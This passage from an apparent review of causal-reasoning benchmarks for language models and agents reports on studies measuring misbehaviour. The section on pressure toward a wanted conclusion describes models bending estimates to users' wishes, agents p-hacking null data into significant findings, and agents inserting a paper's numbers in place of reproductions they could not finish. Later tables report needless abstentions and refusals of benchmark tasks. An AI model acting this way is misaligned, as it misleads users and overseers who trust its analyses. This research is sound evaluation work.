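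Models from 2024 also read causes into correlations when writing headlines. Carro and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts about absurd correlations from a website that collects them, and asked GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write news headlines for them. One result was "How Clean Air in Hilo is Driving Your Craving for Avocado Toast". In the role of a journalist, GPT-4o-Mini wrote a causal headline for 35.4% of the abstracts, Gemini for 28.9% and Claude for 17.5%, including headlines hedged with "may" or "might". In the role of a senior researcher, the rates were 30.1%, 30.9% and 12.9%. An earlier study found exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people, but those releases described real research, so the comparison is loose.

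Carro and colleagues expected the models to do well on the patient records, which require little more than counting. The models did badly on the records but came close to human levels on the headlines, where the internet is full of examples of the error. That contrast suggests that the models imitate their training text, at least for headlines. A direct test would train two models on texts that differ only in their causal wording and compare their summaries. Counting causal phrases in journals shows that the bad examples exist, but not that they cause the models to make the error.

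Text in the prompt may matter as much as text in training. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote headlines as a journalist, 71.7% kept to correlation if the abstract contained causal phrasing, and 85.7% did if it warned that correlation does not imply causation. But GPT-4o-Mini wrote causal headlines slightly more often from abstracts with the warning than from those with causal phrasing. The researchers only sorted the abstracts by the phrases they contained, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

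### Weak knowledge of real-world frequencies

A woman of 45 who doesn't smoke and has a body mass index of 29 might ask a model how likely she is to have diabetes. A good answer requires an accurate estimate of how common diabetes is among people like her. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this kind of knowledge and found that they did poorly overall. The test drew on ten sources of statistics on the US population, covering income, health, drug use, household finances, arrests and other subjects. One question was whether a person of a given age has ever used marijuana. For open models, the researchers read off the probability assigned to each answer. For closed models, they repeated the question and counted the answers. They then compared the results with the survey data.

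Repeated yes-or-no answers may understate what a model has learned. A model that has learned that most 16-year-olds have never used marijuana might sensibly answer "no" every time, which would look like an estimate that none of them have used it. The benchmark includes a second format, which Plečko and colleagues call likelihood prompting.

Some researchers connect poor scores to causal errors through the theorem about Pearl's three levels. Causal assumptions alone do not determine the effect of an action, because formulas such as the adjustment formula also need the observed frequencies. If the frequencies in a model's memory differ from the real ones, its answers about interventions may be wrong even with a correct causal graph.

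The lack of a guarantee does not make an answer wrong, as the invented patients show. Treatment lowered recovery by 5 points among the young and 10 among the old. If a model believes that a share s of patients are young, it will compute an average effect of

s × (−5) + (1 − s) × (−10) points.

The estimated effect is minus 7.5 with the true share of 0.5 and minus 6 with a mistaken share of 0.8. No value of s makes the treatment look helpful. To get the sign wrong, the model must use the wrong recovery rates within the age groups or fail to separate the groups. The model might also have learned the effect directly from a published trial, without learning any of these frequencies.

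When the user supplies a file, the model can get the frequencies from it. The firm's model could count the 300 joiners and their 4 sick days exactly and still misinterpret the gap. Weak knowledge of frequencies therefore explains bad causal answers from memory better than it explains bad analyses of supplied data. It also doesn't explain why the errors would lean towards finding a cause.

### Observational data in the context

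The material in a prompt can sway a model's answer even when it includes the right evidence. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) studied this by training small models from scratch on invented worlds, each a structural causal model with a known answer. In the 50 test worlds, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X raised Y. The model saw a few records from a world, some observational and others interventional, and then predicted Y for several settings of do(X = x).

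Xun first raised the share of interventional examples in training from none to all, while the context held only observational records. The models' predicted responses to X grew larger, but they still pointed in the wrong direction. This is less damning than it sounds, since the hidden confounder kept those records from identifying the effect. The more telling comparison is between models that had different records to read:

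| Records in the context | Right direction | Nearly flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four reversals in the bottom row are about what chance would produce, because even a perfect analysis of such small samples would get the direction wrong in about 9% of worlds. The 19 reversals with both kinds of record are far more than chance would produce.

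Each row is a separately trained model, so the table alone cannot show whether training or context is responsible. Xun took the model trained on both kinds of record and changed only its context. Deleting the observational records stopped the reversals, which doubling the interventional records had not done, and the model then got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. In another test, on 37 worlds, there were 31 right answers and 1 reversal with one observational record, but 17 right answers and 11 reversals with four. Replacing the numbers in those records with zeros removed most of the effect, so the effect came more from the records' content than from their format.

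This is the cleanest experiment on any of the proposed causes, and the furthest from office work. The main models had about 26 million parameters and a vocabulary of 41 symbols. A version with 0.93 billion parameters reversed 14 of 44 worlds with both kinds of record and 3 of 50 with interventional records alone. However, all its responses had shrunk, and it mostly failed on different worlds. We can only guess whether a large model would behave this way. If it did, a firm that supplied its whole personnel file and a short note on a lottery pilot could get an answer that followed the file rather than the note.

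Xun also found that the models learned a default from their training worlds, where every effect was positive. On problems adapted from CLadder, an existing set of causal questions, they predicted positive effects almost regardless of the evidence. Retraining with both positive and negative effects removed the default in worlds like the training ones when the context held only interventional records, but not in the CLadder problems. A large model might learn a similar default from text in which most treatments work. That would be consistent with the high ratings for Batatrim, though experiments in symbolic worlds cannot show that this happened.

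### Pressure towards a wanted conclusion

A user's wording can reveal which answer they want. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, measured the influence of such wording on models using simulated prices from 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. By the end of the simulated period, the merger had raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, with no effect in three other departments. The average increase across all six departments was 4.17%. Because the increases came in gradually, a sound analysis that pooled all departments and months would find about 2%.

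Allen and Peterson gave fourteen models the ability to run code and tested them with three prompts that used the same data and differed only in how the user framed the question. In the first, the user asked the models to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second, the user began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and in the third, the user wanted to show that they did not. Each model received each prompt 30 times, except the four Gemini models, which received each 15 times. The whole test was then repeated with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 responses.

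When only the prompt's wording changed, the models that did best under the neutral prompt tended to shift their estimates in the direction the user wanted. The prompt worded against an effect greatly reduced the estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Pressure from the user can therefore hide a real effect as well as inflate one.

Allen and Peterson argue that a model can adjust its presentation, add caveats or suggest other analyses without changing its estimate. This answers a possible objection, that "I want to show" asks for an argument and a helpful assistant supplies one. Much depends on who reads the result, because a manager who receives only the report does not know, as the person who typed the request does, that the request was one-sided.

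Their further claim, that more capable models bend more, rests on a correlation across the fourteen models, and part of it may come from the arithmetic. They measure a model's compliance as

(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate.

A fall of 2 percentage points counts as 1.0 for a model that started at 2%, but as only 0.1 for one that started at 20%, which is far too high. A model that badly overestimates will therefore look steady as well as inaccurate. A separate nine-point score for method and accuracy also fell most among the best models, but those models had higher scores to begin with and so had more room to drop.

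Stating a mistaken belief has a similar effect to stating a goal. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on 100 of the absurd abstracts. All three wrote more causal headlines when the prompt implied that the user took the correlation for a cause. The increase was largest for GPT-4o-Mini, at 17%. Even with this hint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote causal headlines less often than the other two models did without it.

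Agents that run their own code can also please users by trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. Statisticians call this p-hacking, after the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. When the true effect is zero, a valid test chosen in advance gives a p-value of 0.05 or less about 5% of the time. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every effect was zero and asked for a compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with rates of 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

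If there are no real effects, the chance that at least one of k independent tests is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^k. This gives a rough sense of how much searching such rates imply, since the chance is 54% for 15 tests and 88% for 41. Analyses of one dataset overlap and are not independent, so these are not counts of the tests the agents ran. The search also need not be deliberate. An agent that sees a larger change in employment among teenagers than among adults, and then decides to study teenagers, has already used the result to choose the test.

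Gunsilius and colleagues test whether results drive an agent's choice of method by resetting the agent and rerunning it on subsamples of the data. They compare how often it picks a given analysis when the p-value looks favourable with how often it picks that analysis overall. A ratio of 1 means that the results made no difference. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, the ratio for GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly 2, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to one specification. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna reached 2.42 even though it explicitly tried to restrain its own search. Because the prompt stays the same across reruns, the test does not measure how much the request for something compelling adds.

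*AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, from earlier in 2026, found much less distortion of the estimates. Researchers told Claude Code and Codex to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to a hypothesis that predicted a negative effect. Over 20 runs each, the share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, with overlapping confidence intervals. The agents' rules for judging whether the hypothesis was supported changed more. For example, Codex decided in 5 runs instead of 1 that a significant result on either of two measures would count as support. These agents had a fixed hypothesis, whereas those asked for a compelling finding could look for one anywhere in the data, which may partly explain why the results differed. The studies also used different models.

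Pressure that acts mainly on the verdict can bias the conclusion while the code and estimates still look sound. Pressure can also lead an agent to report results that its analysis did not produce. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) asked the same two agents to reproduce published results, and the agents correctly reported that they could not complete some of the reproductions. When a new prompt told them to explore defensible alternatives and select whatever came closest to the original paper, both agents stopped reporting that they could not complete the work. They filled the gaps with numbers from the paper, producing plausible but wrong results.

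## Test results when the data are given

Early tests of causal reasoning in language models were text puzzles with no data file. In Corr2Cause, from 2023, the model is told which variables correlate and which are independent, and must decide whether a causal claim follows. For example, a puzzle might state that A correlates with B and B with C, while A and C are independent. On the usual assumptions, including that no other variables are involved, it follows that A causes B, because only a graph with B as a collider fits those facts. CLadder, from the same year, contains short stories with questions at all three of Pearl's levels. According to Leban and colleagues, CLadder builds these problems from templates over a fixed set of graphs and supplies the necessary probabilities in the prompt.

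A model can answer a CLadder question by picking the right formula and filling in the numbers. The firm with the exercise programme needs a model that can also get the numbers from a file and detect when the file lacks data the formula requires.

### CausalPitfalls: adding a dataset

Du and colleagues attached data to the questions in their benchmark, CausalPitfalls. It has 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets of more than 500 rows each, in six categories:

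- confounding and misleading associations
- experiments and interventions
- counterfactuals
- mediation, meaning effects that work through an intermediate variable
- discovering which variable causes which
- carrying a conclusion over to another population or setting

The categories divide into 15 challenges, such as Simpson's paradox, each with five questions of increasing difficulty. The easiest version names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it. The hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome.

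GPT-4o marked the answers against a list of points. For Simpson's paradox, full marks required the model to acknowledge the confounder, find the relationship within the subgroups and state that the pooled figures mislead. The benchmark's main measure, causal reliability, is the average percentage of available marks across the 15 challenges, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of the conclusions were wrong. Three doctoral students in statistics re-marked 150 of the answers, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum.

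These are the scores for seven of the ten models, with and without the chance to write code:

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, with code | Hardest version, direct | Hardest version, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7% | 43.0% | 17.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4% | 36.1% | 16.4% | 16.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 29.4% | 8.3% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 37.3% | 7.7% | 19.7% |
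| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4% | 31.8% | 8.2% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 12.9% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4% | 7.7% | 3.8% | 2.7% |

The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, but the newest models tested, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025. The scores are therefore for models that are now at least eighteen months old.

Code helped the stronger models, which could work from summary statistics instead of raw rows. It hurt some of the small models because their programs often failed, though one attempt at debugging brought their scores back to about what they were without code. The effect also varied by subject. With code, o4-mini's score rose from 41% to 62% on confounding but fell from 58% to 50% on mediation and from 37% to 27% on discovering causal structure. Every model scored below 19% on counterfactuals, with or without code.

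Without code, o4-mini scored 61% on the easiest questions, which spelled out what to do, and 18% on the hardest, which gave no hints. This drop matters most for ordinary use, because someone who asks whether a programme worked rarely knows which confounder to mention.

In a separate demonstration, Du and colleagues invented data in which a drink either improved or damaged health, and presented each version under two brand names, "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model was therefore right in two of the four.

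Models also gave causal explanations for differences that chance could explain. Du and colleagues gave them real figures on Dutch research grants and asked whether they showed a bias in favour of men. Every model tested either attributed the raw difference in success rates to gender or invoked Simpson's paradox. But women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive fields, and no field showed statistical evidence of bias after correction for multiple comparisons.

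### How CausalDS builds and grades a task

CausalPitfalls does not cover instrumental variables or hidden confounding, which Du and colleagues list as possible extensions. CausalDS covers both. Its latest version tests twelve agents, more than the July 2026 version did.

Leban and colleagues use a program to generate each test case, which they call a scene. The program picks a causal graph from a set of common shapes, such as a chain, a confounder or an instrument, and sometimes adds further pieces. A language model names the variables and writes a story about them, and further checks compare both with the graph. The program then turns the graph into a structural causal model and uses its equations to generate the data. The agent receives the story and the data but not the equations. The grader can use the equations to calculate the exact effect of one variable on another, such as irrigation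 on erosion, which nobody knows for a real farm.

In many scenes, the program also replaces a variable in the file with several noisy measurements of it and provides the true values for a small subset of rows. The agent can use that subset to learn how the measurements relate to the variable. Confounders that the story describes as unobserved, such as soil permeability, stay hidden in every row. Noise makes an effect harder to estimate but does not change whether it counts as identifiable, because Leban and colleagues determine identifiability from the graph of the true variables. The agent has to work with the files it receives, whereas models tested on ACED choose experiments.

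An agent abstains by writing a value such as "null" or "unknown" in its answer file. If the effect is not identifiable, only abstaining passes. If it is identifiable, abstaining fails, and the ordinary grader compares any other answer with the truth.

The realistic exam has 100 tasks in a mixture modelled on real datasets, and an agent can answer 49 of them from the story alone. The hard exam has 200 tasks and concentrates on identification and effects. Of its 167 tasks with data, 143 use the two noisiest kinds of measurement. The correct answers take these forms:

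| Correct answer | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| An exact answer, such as a sign or a yes or no | 18 | 41 |
| Abstention | 16 | 56 |
| A number or a set of predictions | 25 | 34 |
| An interval | 14 | 59 |
| A graph or a set of variables | 27 | 10 |

Each agent took both exams three times, which produced 10,800 graded answers.

### Pass rates and overall places

The pass rate covers only the tasks that an agent simply passes or fails, which are those in the first two rows of the table plus any others on which it wrongly abstains. It therefore reflects about a third of the realistic exam and half of the hard one. The overall place also takes account of numerical errors. Here are nine of the twelve agents:

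| Agent | Realistic pass rate | Realistic place | Hard pass rate | Hard place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 1 | 90.4% | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 5 | 85.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 4 | 83.9% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.8% | 9 | 78.5% | 5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 2 | 73.0% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 11 | 69.0% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 8 | 65.2% | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 3 | 64.5% | 6 |
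| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 12 | 47.4% | 12 |

DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Gemma are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their parameters. Among open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 had the highest pass rate on the realistic exam, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest on the hard exam, and GLM 5.3 ranked best overall.

Claude Fable 5.1's pass rate on the realistic tasks is low partly because its provider's safety system refused some of them, and a missing answer counts as a failure. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues discarded 67 of 686 candidate scenes because they had triggered a refusal from Fable in a trial pass, so Fable's pass rates on the hard exam and the realistic tasks are not comparable. The rates on the realistic tasks are also imprecise because there were few tasks. The 95% interval runs from 84% to 99% for GPT-6 Astra and from 52% to 81% for Fable.

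GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rate on the hard exam but came fourth overall because of how the score weighs numerical errors. The score, for which lower is better, is

share of pass-or-fail tasks × (1 − pass rate) + share of numerical tasks × numerical error + share of set tasks × set error.

For Astra, the hard exam divided into 97 pass-or-fail tasks, 93 numerical tasks and 10 that asked for a set. Its numerical error was 1.475 and its set error was zero, so its score was

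0.485 × 0.096 + 0.465 × 1.475 ≈ 0.05 + 0.69 = 0.73.

Astra would have scored 0.69 even with a perfect pass rate, still worse than DeepSeek's 0.64. GLM 5.3 failed 27% of its pass-or-fail tasks but scored 0.56 because its numerical error was only 0.99.

Most of this shortfall came from Astra's intervals. The standard score for a 95% interval adds its width to 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value. Suppose the true effect is 1.00. An interval from 0.90 to 0.96 scores 0.06 + 40 × 0.04 = 1.66, while one from 0.80 to 1.06, with the same centre, scores only 0.26. A few very bad intervals can therefore dominate an average, so Leban and colleagues cap each interval's error at 10.

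The choice of average also affects the ranking. When the agents are ranked by median interval error instead, GLM drops from first to fourth, Fable takes first place and Astra rises to third. The same four agents fill the top places under both measures, but their order depends on how much weight a reader gives to occasional large errors.

### Intervals that miss the true effect

For all twelve agents, the 95% intervals contained the true effect much less than 95% of the time. Of 2,231 intervals for effects of various kinds, 39% contained the true effect. The share was 79% with clean data and 29% with the noisiest measurements. Leban and colleagues classify 72% of the misses as correctly centred but too narrow. The typical interval in this class needed to be 2.7 times as wide to reach the true value.

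Nearly all the agents' scripts computed their intervals by re-estimating the effect on random resamples of the data, using a formula for the standard error, or both. These methods mainly measure sampling error, though an analyst can extend them to cover uncertainty about the measurements. The agents whose intervals contained the true effect used much the same methods.

Some of these misses were poorly centred. In one hard scene, the treatment works through an intermediate variable, and most of the file's measurements of that variable are noisy. Noise of this kind pulls a regression's estimate of the effect towards zero. The true effect was −0.121, but Claude Fable 5.1 estimated −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and called the effect "essentially null". All eight leading agents missed the true effect in every run.

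Leban and colleagues still class this case as an acceptable estimate with a bad interval. Their error measure divides the size of the error by one plus a scale. If the scale is the size of the true effect, Fable's error is 0.104 / 1.121 ≈ 0.09, which matches their reported figure and is well below their limit of 0.25. An estimate of zero would then be acceptable for any true effect up to 1/3 in size, because (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.25. The 72% can therefore include cases in which the agent would have told a user that a real effect did not exist.

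### Missed and false abstentions

The agents rarely misread the stories, failing to reconstruct the graph in only 3 of the 10,800 graded answers. In 59% of the valid but wrong answers to pass-or-fail tasks, the agent claimed that an effect was identifiable when it was not. In another 19%, the agent abstained when it could have estimated the effect, and in 17% it gave the wrong sign. Of the 796 unsupported claims, 502 came from scenes built around an instrument, and 243 from larger graphs that contained something resembling one.

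The next table shows the two kinds of abstention error. A missed abstention occurs when the agent should have abstained but didn't. Usually it gave an answer instead, but an invalid answer also counts. A false abstention occurs when the agent declines a question that has an answer. The percentages are out of all tasks on which the agent abstained or should have abstained.

| Agent | Missed, realistic | Missed, hard | False, realistic | False, hard |
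|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.9% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.0% | 8.8% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.7% | 18.1% | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 54.2% | 21.7% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.8% | 10.5% | 5.7% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.6% | 30.8% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 48.3% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
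| Gemma 4 26B | 65.2% | 44.6% | 5.7% | 20.2% |

GPT-6 Astra's high pass rates come largely from abstaining at the right times. On the hard exam's exact-answer tasks, it passed 78%, compared with 85% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of GPT-6 Astra's errors on these tasks were wrong signs.

False abstentions were concentrated in front-door scenes, where the effect is identifiable even though an unobserved factor influences both treatment and outcome. Some agents noticed that the factor was unobserved, concluded that the effect was not identifiable and stopped. The average pass rate on the hard exam's front-door scenes was 41%, ranging from 4% for Gemma to 87% for Astra. An agent that abstains often may therefore just be reacting to any mention of a hidden confounder.

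Whether a task asks for an estimate also seems to affect how often models abstain correctly. On the hard exam, Claude Opus 4.8 abstained correctly in 88% of attempts at questions about identification, but in only 52% of attempts at tasks that asked for an estimate. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 79% and 36%. The contrast is only suggestive, because there were just eight identification tasks and 22 estimation tasks, and the two groups used different scenes. It would fit a tendency to produce a number when asked for one.

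An agent's result on a single run can also be misleading. Six hard tasks, like the irrigation question, asked which variables an analyst must not adjust for when the effect was not identifiable. GPT-5.5 abstained at least once on all six tasks, but in all three runs on only two. DeepSeek abstained at least once on five and in every run on one.

The story around the numbers can change an agent's answer, though less often than the brand name did in the drink example. Leban and colleagues presented each of ten problems with four different stories and kept the numbers the same. Kimi K2.6's results changed noticeably on two problems and Qwen 3.6 35B's on five. In one front-door problem, both models abstained on the same two stories, and Kimi gave identical estimates for the other two. In another problem, a hidden confounder made the effect unidentifiable. Qwen recognised this in three stories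 but not in the fourth, where the confounder was rainfall and the measurements came from gauges and satellites. It argued from those measurements that the effect was identifiable, without the extra assumptions that such an argument needs.

### Would an economist accept the instrument?

Most of the claims counted as unsupported are counted that way under a standard that not every analyst applies. Economists often estimate effects with instruments, and might accept such an estimate for the whole population if they had good reason to believe that the effect is the same for everyone. Agents that failed these tasks may have assumed this rather than misunderstood the problem.

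The irrigation question, as Leban and colleagues print it, leaves some room for this defence because it does not specify whether identification has to follow from the graph alone. An agent can answer that no valid adjustment set exists but the effect is "otherwise identifiable", or that the effect is not identifiable at all. Seven of the twelve agents chose the first answer in all three runs, and the grader marked it wrong.

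The recorded reasoning of four agents that gave the first answer, three of them among those seven, shows that they reached it in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to the economist's defence. It wrote that an instrument might identify the effect under linearity, then claimed that the story described a linear relationship, though the story does not describe one. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the subsidy gives the effect only for farmers whose decision it changes, but set this aside, guessing that the question came from a course and that "the problem might not be that nuanced". Qwen 3.6 35B checked that the subsidy was a valid instrument but did not address which farmers' effect it measured. Gemma 4 26B, the one outside the seven, simply asserted that an instrument was enough.

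Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly abstained, but part of its argument was faulty. In the story, a farmer irrigates only if the subsidy is large enough and the soil is permeable enough. Gemini argued that this threshold rules out the linear model that would justify the estimate. But the threshold determines who irrigates, and it is compatible with a constant effect of irrigation on erosion, which the instrument calculation requires. A correct abstention is therefore also weak evidence that the agent understood the problem.

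The defence is harder to sustain when a task asks for a number. In a scene with fossil reserves as the instrument, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that the population effect was not identified without further assumptions, then estimated it anyway. As in the firm's lottery, it divided the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the treatment. The instrument explained only 0.6% of the variation in the treatment, so small errors in the estimated effect on the treatment could change the result greatly. Opus justified the calculation by inferring a constant effect from an ordinary regression, which does not establish that the effect is constant. Several agents also changed their answers between runs of the same task, which would be unusual if they had chosen their assumptions deliberately.

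Still, the grading is limited because CausalDS accepts only abstention in these cases. An economist who writes "if the effect is the same for every farm, it is 2 tons per hectare" is not showing causal confusion, because the sentence states its assumption, but an agent would get no credit for the same answer. Some of the 502 claims in instrument scenes might have been acceptable in a report that stated the assumption. The recorded reasoning suggests that many would not, but Leban and colleagues detail only a few cases, as illustrations. A version of the test that accepted conditional estimates could measure how often such claims reflect causal confusion.

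### Applying evidence to the wrong question

An instrument can provide good evidence about the people whose choices it changes but little about everyone else. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) test whether models detect this kind of mismatch between the evidence and the causal question. They wrote 49 pairs of prompts about imaginary studies. The prompts in each pair contain the same evidence, word for word, but different causal questions.

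In one example, treated and comparison schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before the treatment began. This suggests that the trends would have stayed similar without the treatment, which supports comparing the schools' later sixth-grade results. It does not show whether their ninth-grade results can be compared. In another example, researchers want to use letters encouraging households to install smart electricity meters as an instrument. The letters also reduce electricity use in homes that cannot install a meter, because they contain tips on saving energy. This counts against using the letters as an instrument, but it does not show whether pressure from landlords to renovate creates a separate problem.

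The model must decide whether the evidence favours the condition, challenges it, leaves it unresolved or concerns a different question. It gets credit for a pair only if it labels both prompts correctly. A model that responds only to how favourable the evidence sounds will give both prompts the same label and fail. Two human reviewers, working independently, agreed on 95 of the 98 prompts, so the distinctions were clear to people.

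Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, chose the right label for both prompts in 4 of the 49 pairs. Kong and Li also trained a simple linear classifier on 144 separate prompts to predict the correct label from a model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt. The classifier got 21 pairs right with the hidden state of Qwen2.5, 21 with that of Qwen3-8B and 18 with that of Llama-3.1-8B. When they removed the evidence from the Qwen2.5 prompts, the classifier got none right.

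Qwen2.5's internal state therefore held more information about the match between evidence and question than its answers showed. Part of the gap may come from the classifier's training on labelled examples, which the model had not seen. A classifier trained on the model's scores for the four possible answers got 8 pairs right, which suggests that training explains some of the gap but not all of it. The method also cannot show that the model would use the information when writing an analysis. All three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the prompt asked for a single letter with no reasoning. Kong and Li suggest applying the same design to generated answers, which would allow a direct test of larger models that reason before they reply.

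## Test results when the model must choose the experiments

The agents in CausalDS receive a file and cannot collect more data. An analyst at the firm with the exercise programme could run an experiment, for example by allocating places by lottery and waiting a year for the results. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can gather causal evidence for themselves. In its first part, ACED-REPAIR, an agent has to find out why a production system's output fell and recommend a fix. In the second, ACED-QUERY, the agent also collects its own data, but the question tells it which comparison or decision matters. A program simulates each system from a hidden causal model, so the grader can calculate the result of any action, including ones the agent never tried.

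### One failing greenhouse

In one ACED-REPAIR world, a greenhouse's yield has dropped. The agent receives a report on the situation and a list of about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. It does not know that irrigation is running at about 12.1 pulses a day when the best setting is 25.6. The wrong setting locks up micronutrients and damages the leaves through two hidden stages, which lowers the yield. The agent can't measure the micronutrient lockout, but it can measure dead leaf tissue, which is a marker of it.

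Other variables could mislead the agent. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause, and three controls lower the yield above a certain dose. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because of a hidden confounder, the planting cohort. Chen and colleagues call such variables decoys.

On each turn the agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, run Python code on the data so far, or submit an answer. It has 15 experiments and 32 turns. A sound investigation might measure once, try the most promising controls one at a time, find that more irrigation helps, and use the remaining experiments to look for the best level. Setting irrigation to 25.6 pulses raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

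Knowing about greenhouses helps little, because the program that builds the worlds assigns causal roles to the names at random, so irrigation might do nothing in the next greenhouse. This prevents a model from succeeding by recalling what usually goes wrong. A real grower would start with that knowledge, so the test is harder than the job in this respect.

### Nine causal structures

Each world has one of nine causal structures. In each, something different defeats an agent that picks a fix from correlations without testing it. The table also gives the fix rate, the percentage of worlds in which the recommended fix worked:

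| Structure | What misleads | What works | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A variable that shares a cause with the outcome looks like a cause | Change the setting upstream | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Collider or selection | A selection process has filtered the records | Compare interventions, not the filtered records | 56 | 50 | 58 |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the opposite sign to the effect | Move the control against the correlation | 56 | 39 | 38 |
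| Instrument only | The cause is hidden, and only one setting reaches it | Find that setting and its dose | 83 | 61 | 65 |
| Surrogate trap | One control moves the reported outcome but not the true objective | Ignore that control | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| Dose window | The benefit peaks at a middle dose | Test doses on both sides of the peak | 72 | 61 | 37 |
| Competing causes | Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | Fix both | 6 | 0 | 2 |
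| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | Combine them | 61 | 50 | 3 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | Treat according to a measured marker, and fix a second cause | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At the firm, a surrogate trap would be a rule that discouraged employees from reporting sick days without making them any healthier.

Opus was tested on 60 worlds per structure. The two GPT models were tested on only six per structure, with three attempts at each, so Astra's 6% is one success in 18 attempts. No model repaired more than 6% of the worlds with competing causes or a hidden subtype. The hidden-subtype worlds also contain a second cause, so agents may have failed there because they missed that cause rather than because they could not find a policy for the subgroups.

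### Grading the fix and the explanation

The grader scores a fix by how much of the possible improvement it recovers. Write U(a) for the average true objective after intervention a, ∅ for doing nothing, and a* for the best intervention that a search of the hidden model found. A recommended intervention â has the benefit

B(â) = max(0, [U(â) − U(∅)] / [U(a*) − U(∅)]).

The benefit B is 0 if the agent does nothing or makes things worse, and a fix passes if B is at least 0.9. If we treat the greenhouse's two yields as averages, the possible gain is 350, so a fix must raise the yield to at least 690 + 0.9 × 350 = 1,005. If two causes each account for half the loss and their effects add up, an agent that removes only one of them has a benefit of 0.5 and fails. The low fix rates for competing causes therefore don't rule out that agents often find one of the two.

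A separate check scores the agent's causal account. The agent must name the marker, list the decoys and give the direction of each lever's effect (a lever is a control that acts on the cause). The average score across these items must be at least 0.8. The decoy score is the number of correctly named decoys divided by the number of variables on the agent's list, the true list or both.

The greenhouse has one lever, so the score averages three items. Suppose that canopy temperature and soil moisture are the only decoys, and that an agent gets the marker and the lever right but lists only soil moisture as a decoy. It scores (1 + 1/2 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.83 and passes. If it also lists a reading that is not a decoy, it scores (1 + 1/3 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.78 and fails. An agent that names the wrong marker always fails here, because the other two items can bring the average to at most 0.67.

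The benchmark accepts an answer only if both the fix and the account pass. Acceptance rates, averaged over three runs on 54 worlds, were 43% for GPT-6 Astra, 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model scored below 4%.

Opus's working fixes failed the second check more often than those of the other two models. Its fixes worked in 38% of attempts, but fewer than half of those came with an acceptable account, compared with about 80% for Astra and 73% for Sol. Even when the fix works, a report that also blames a decoy contains causal confusion, and a plant manager might later act on that part.

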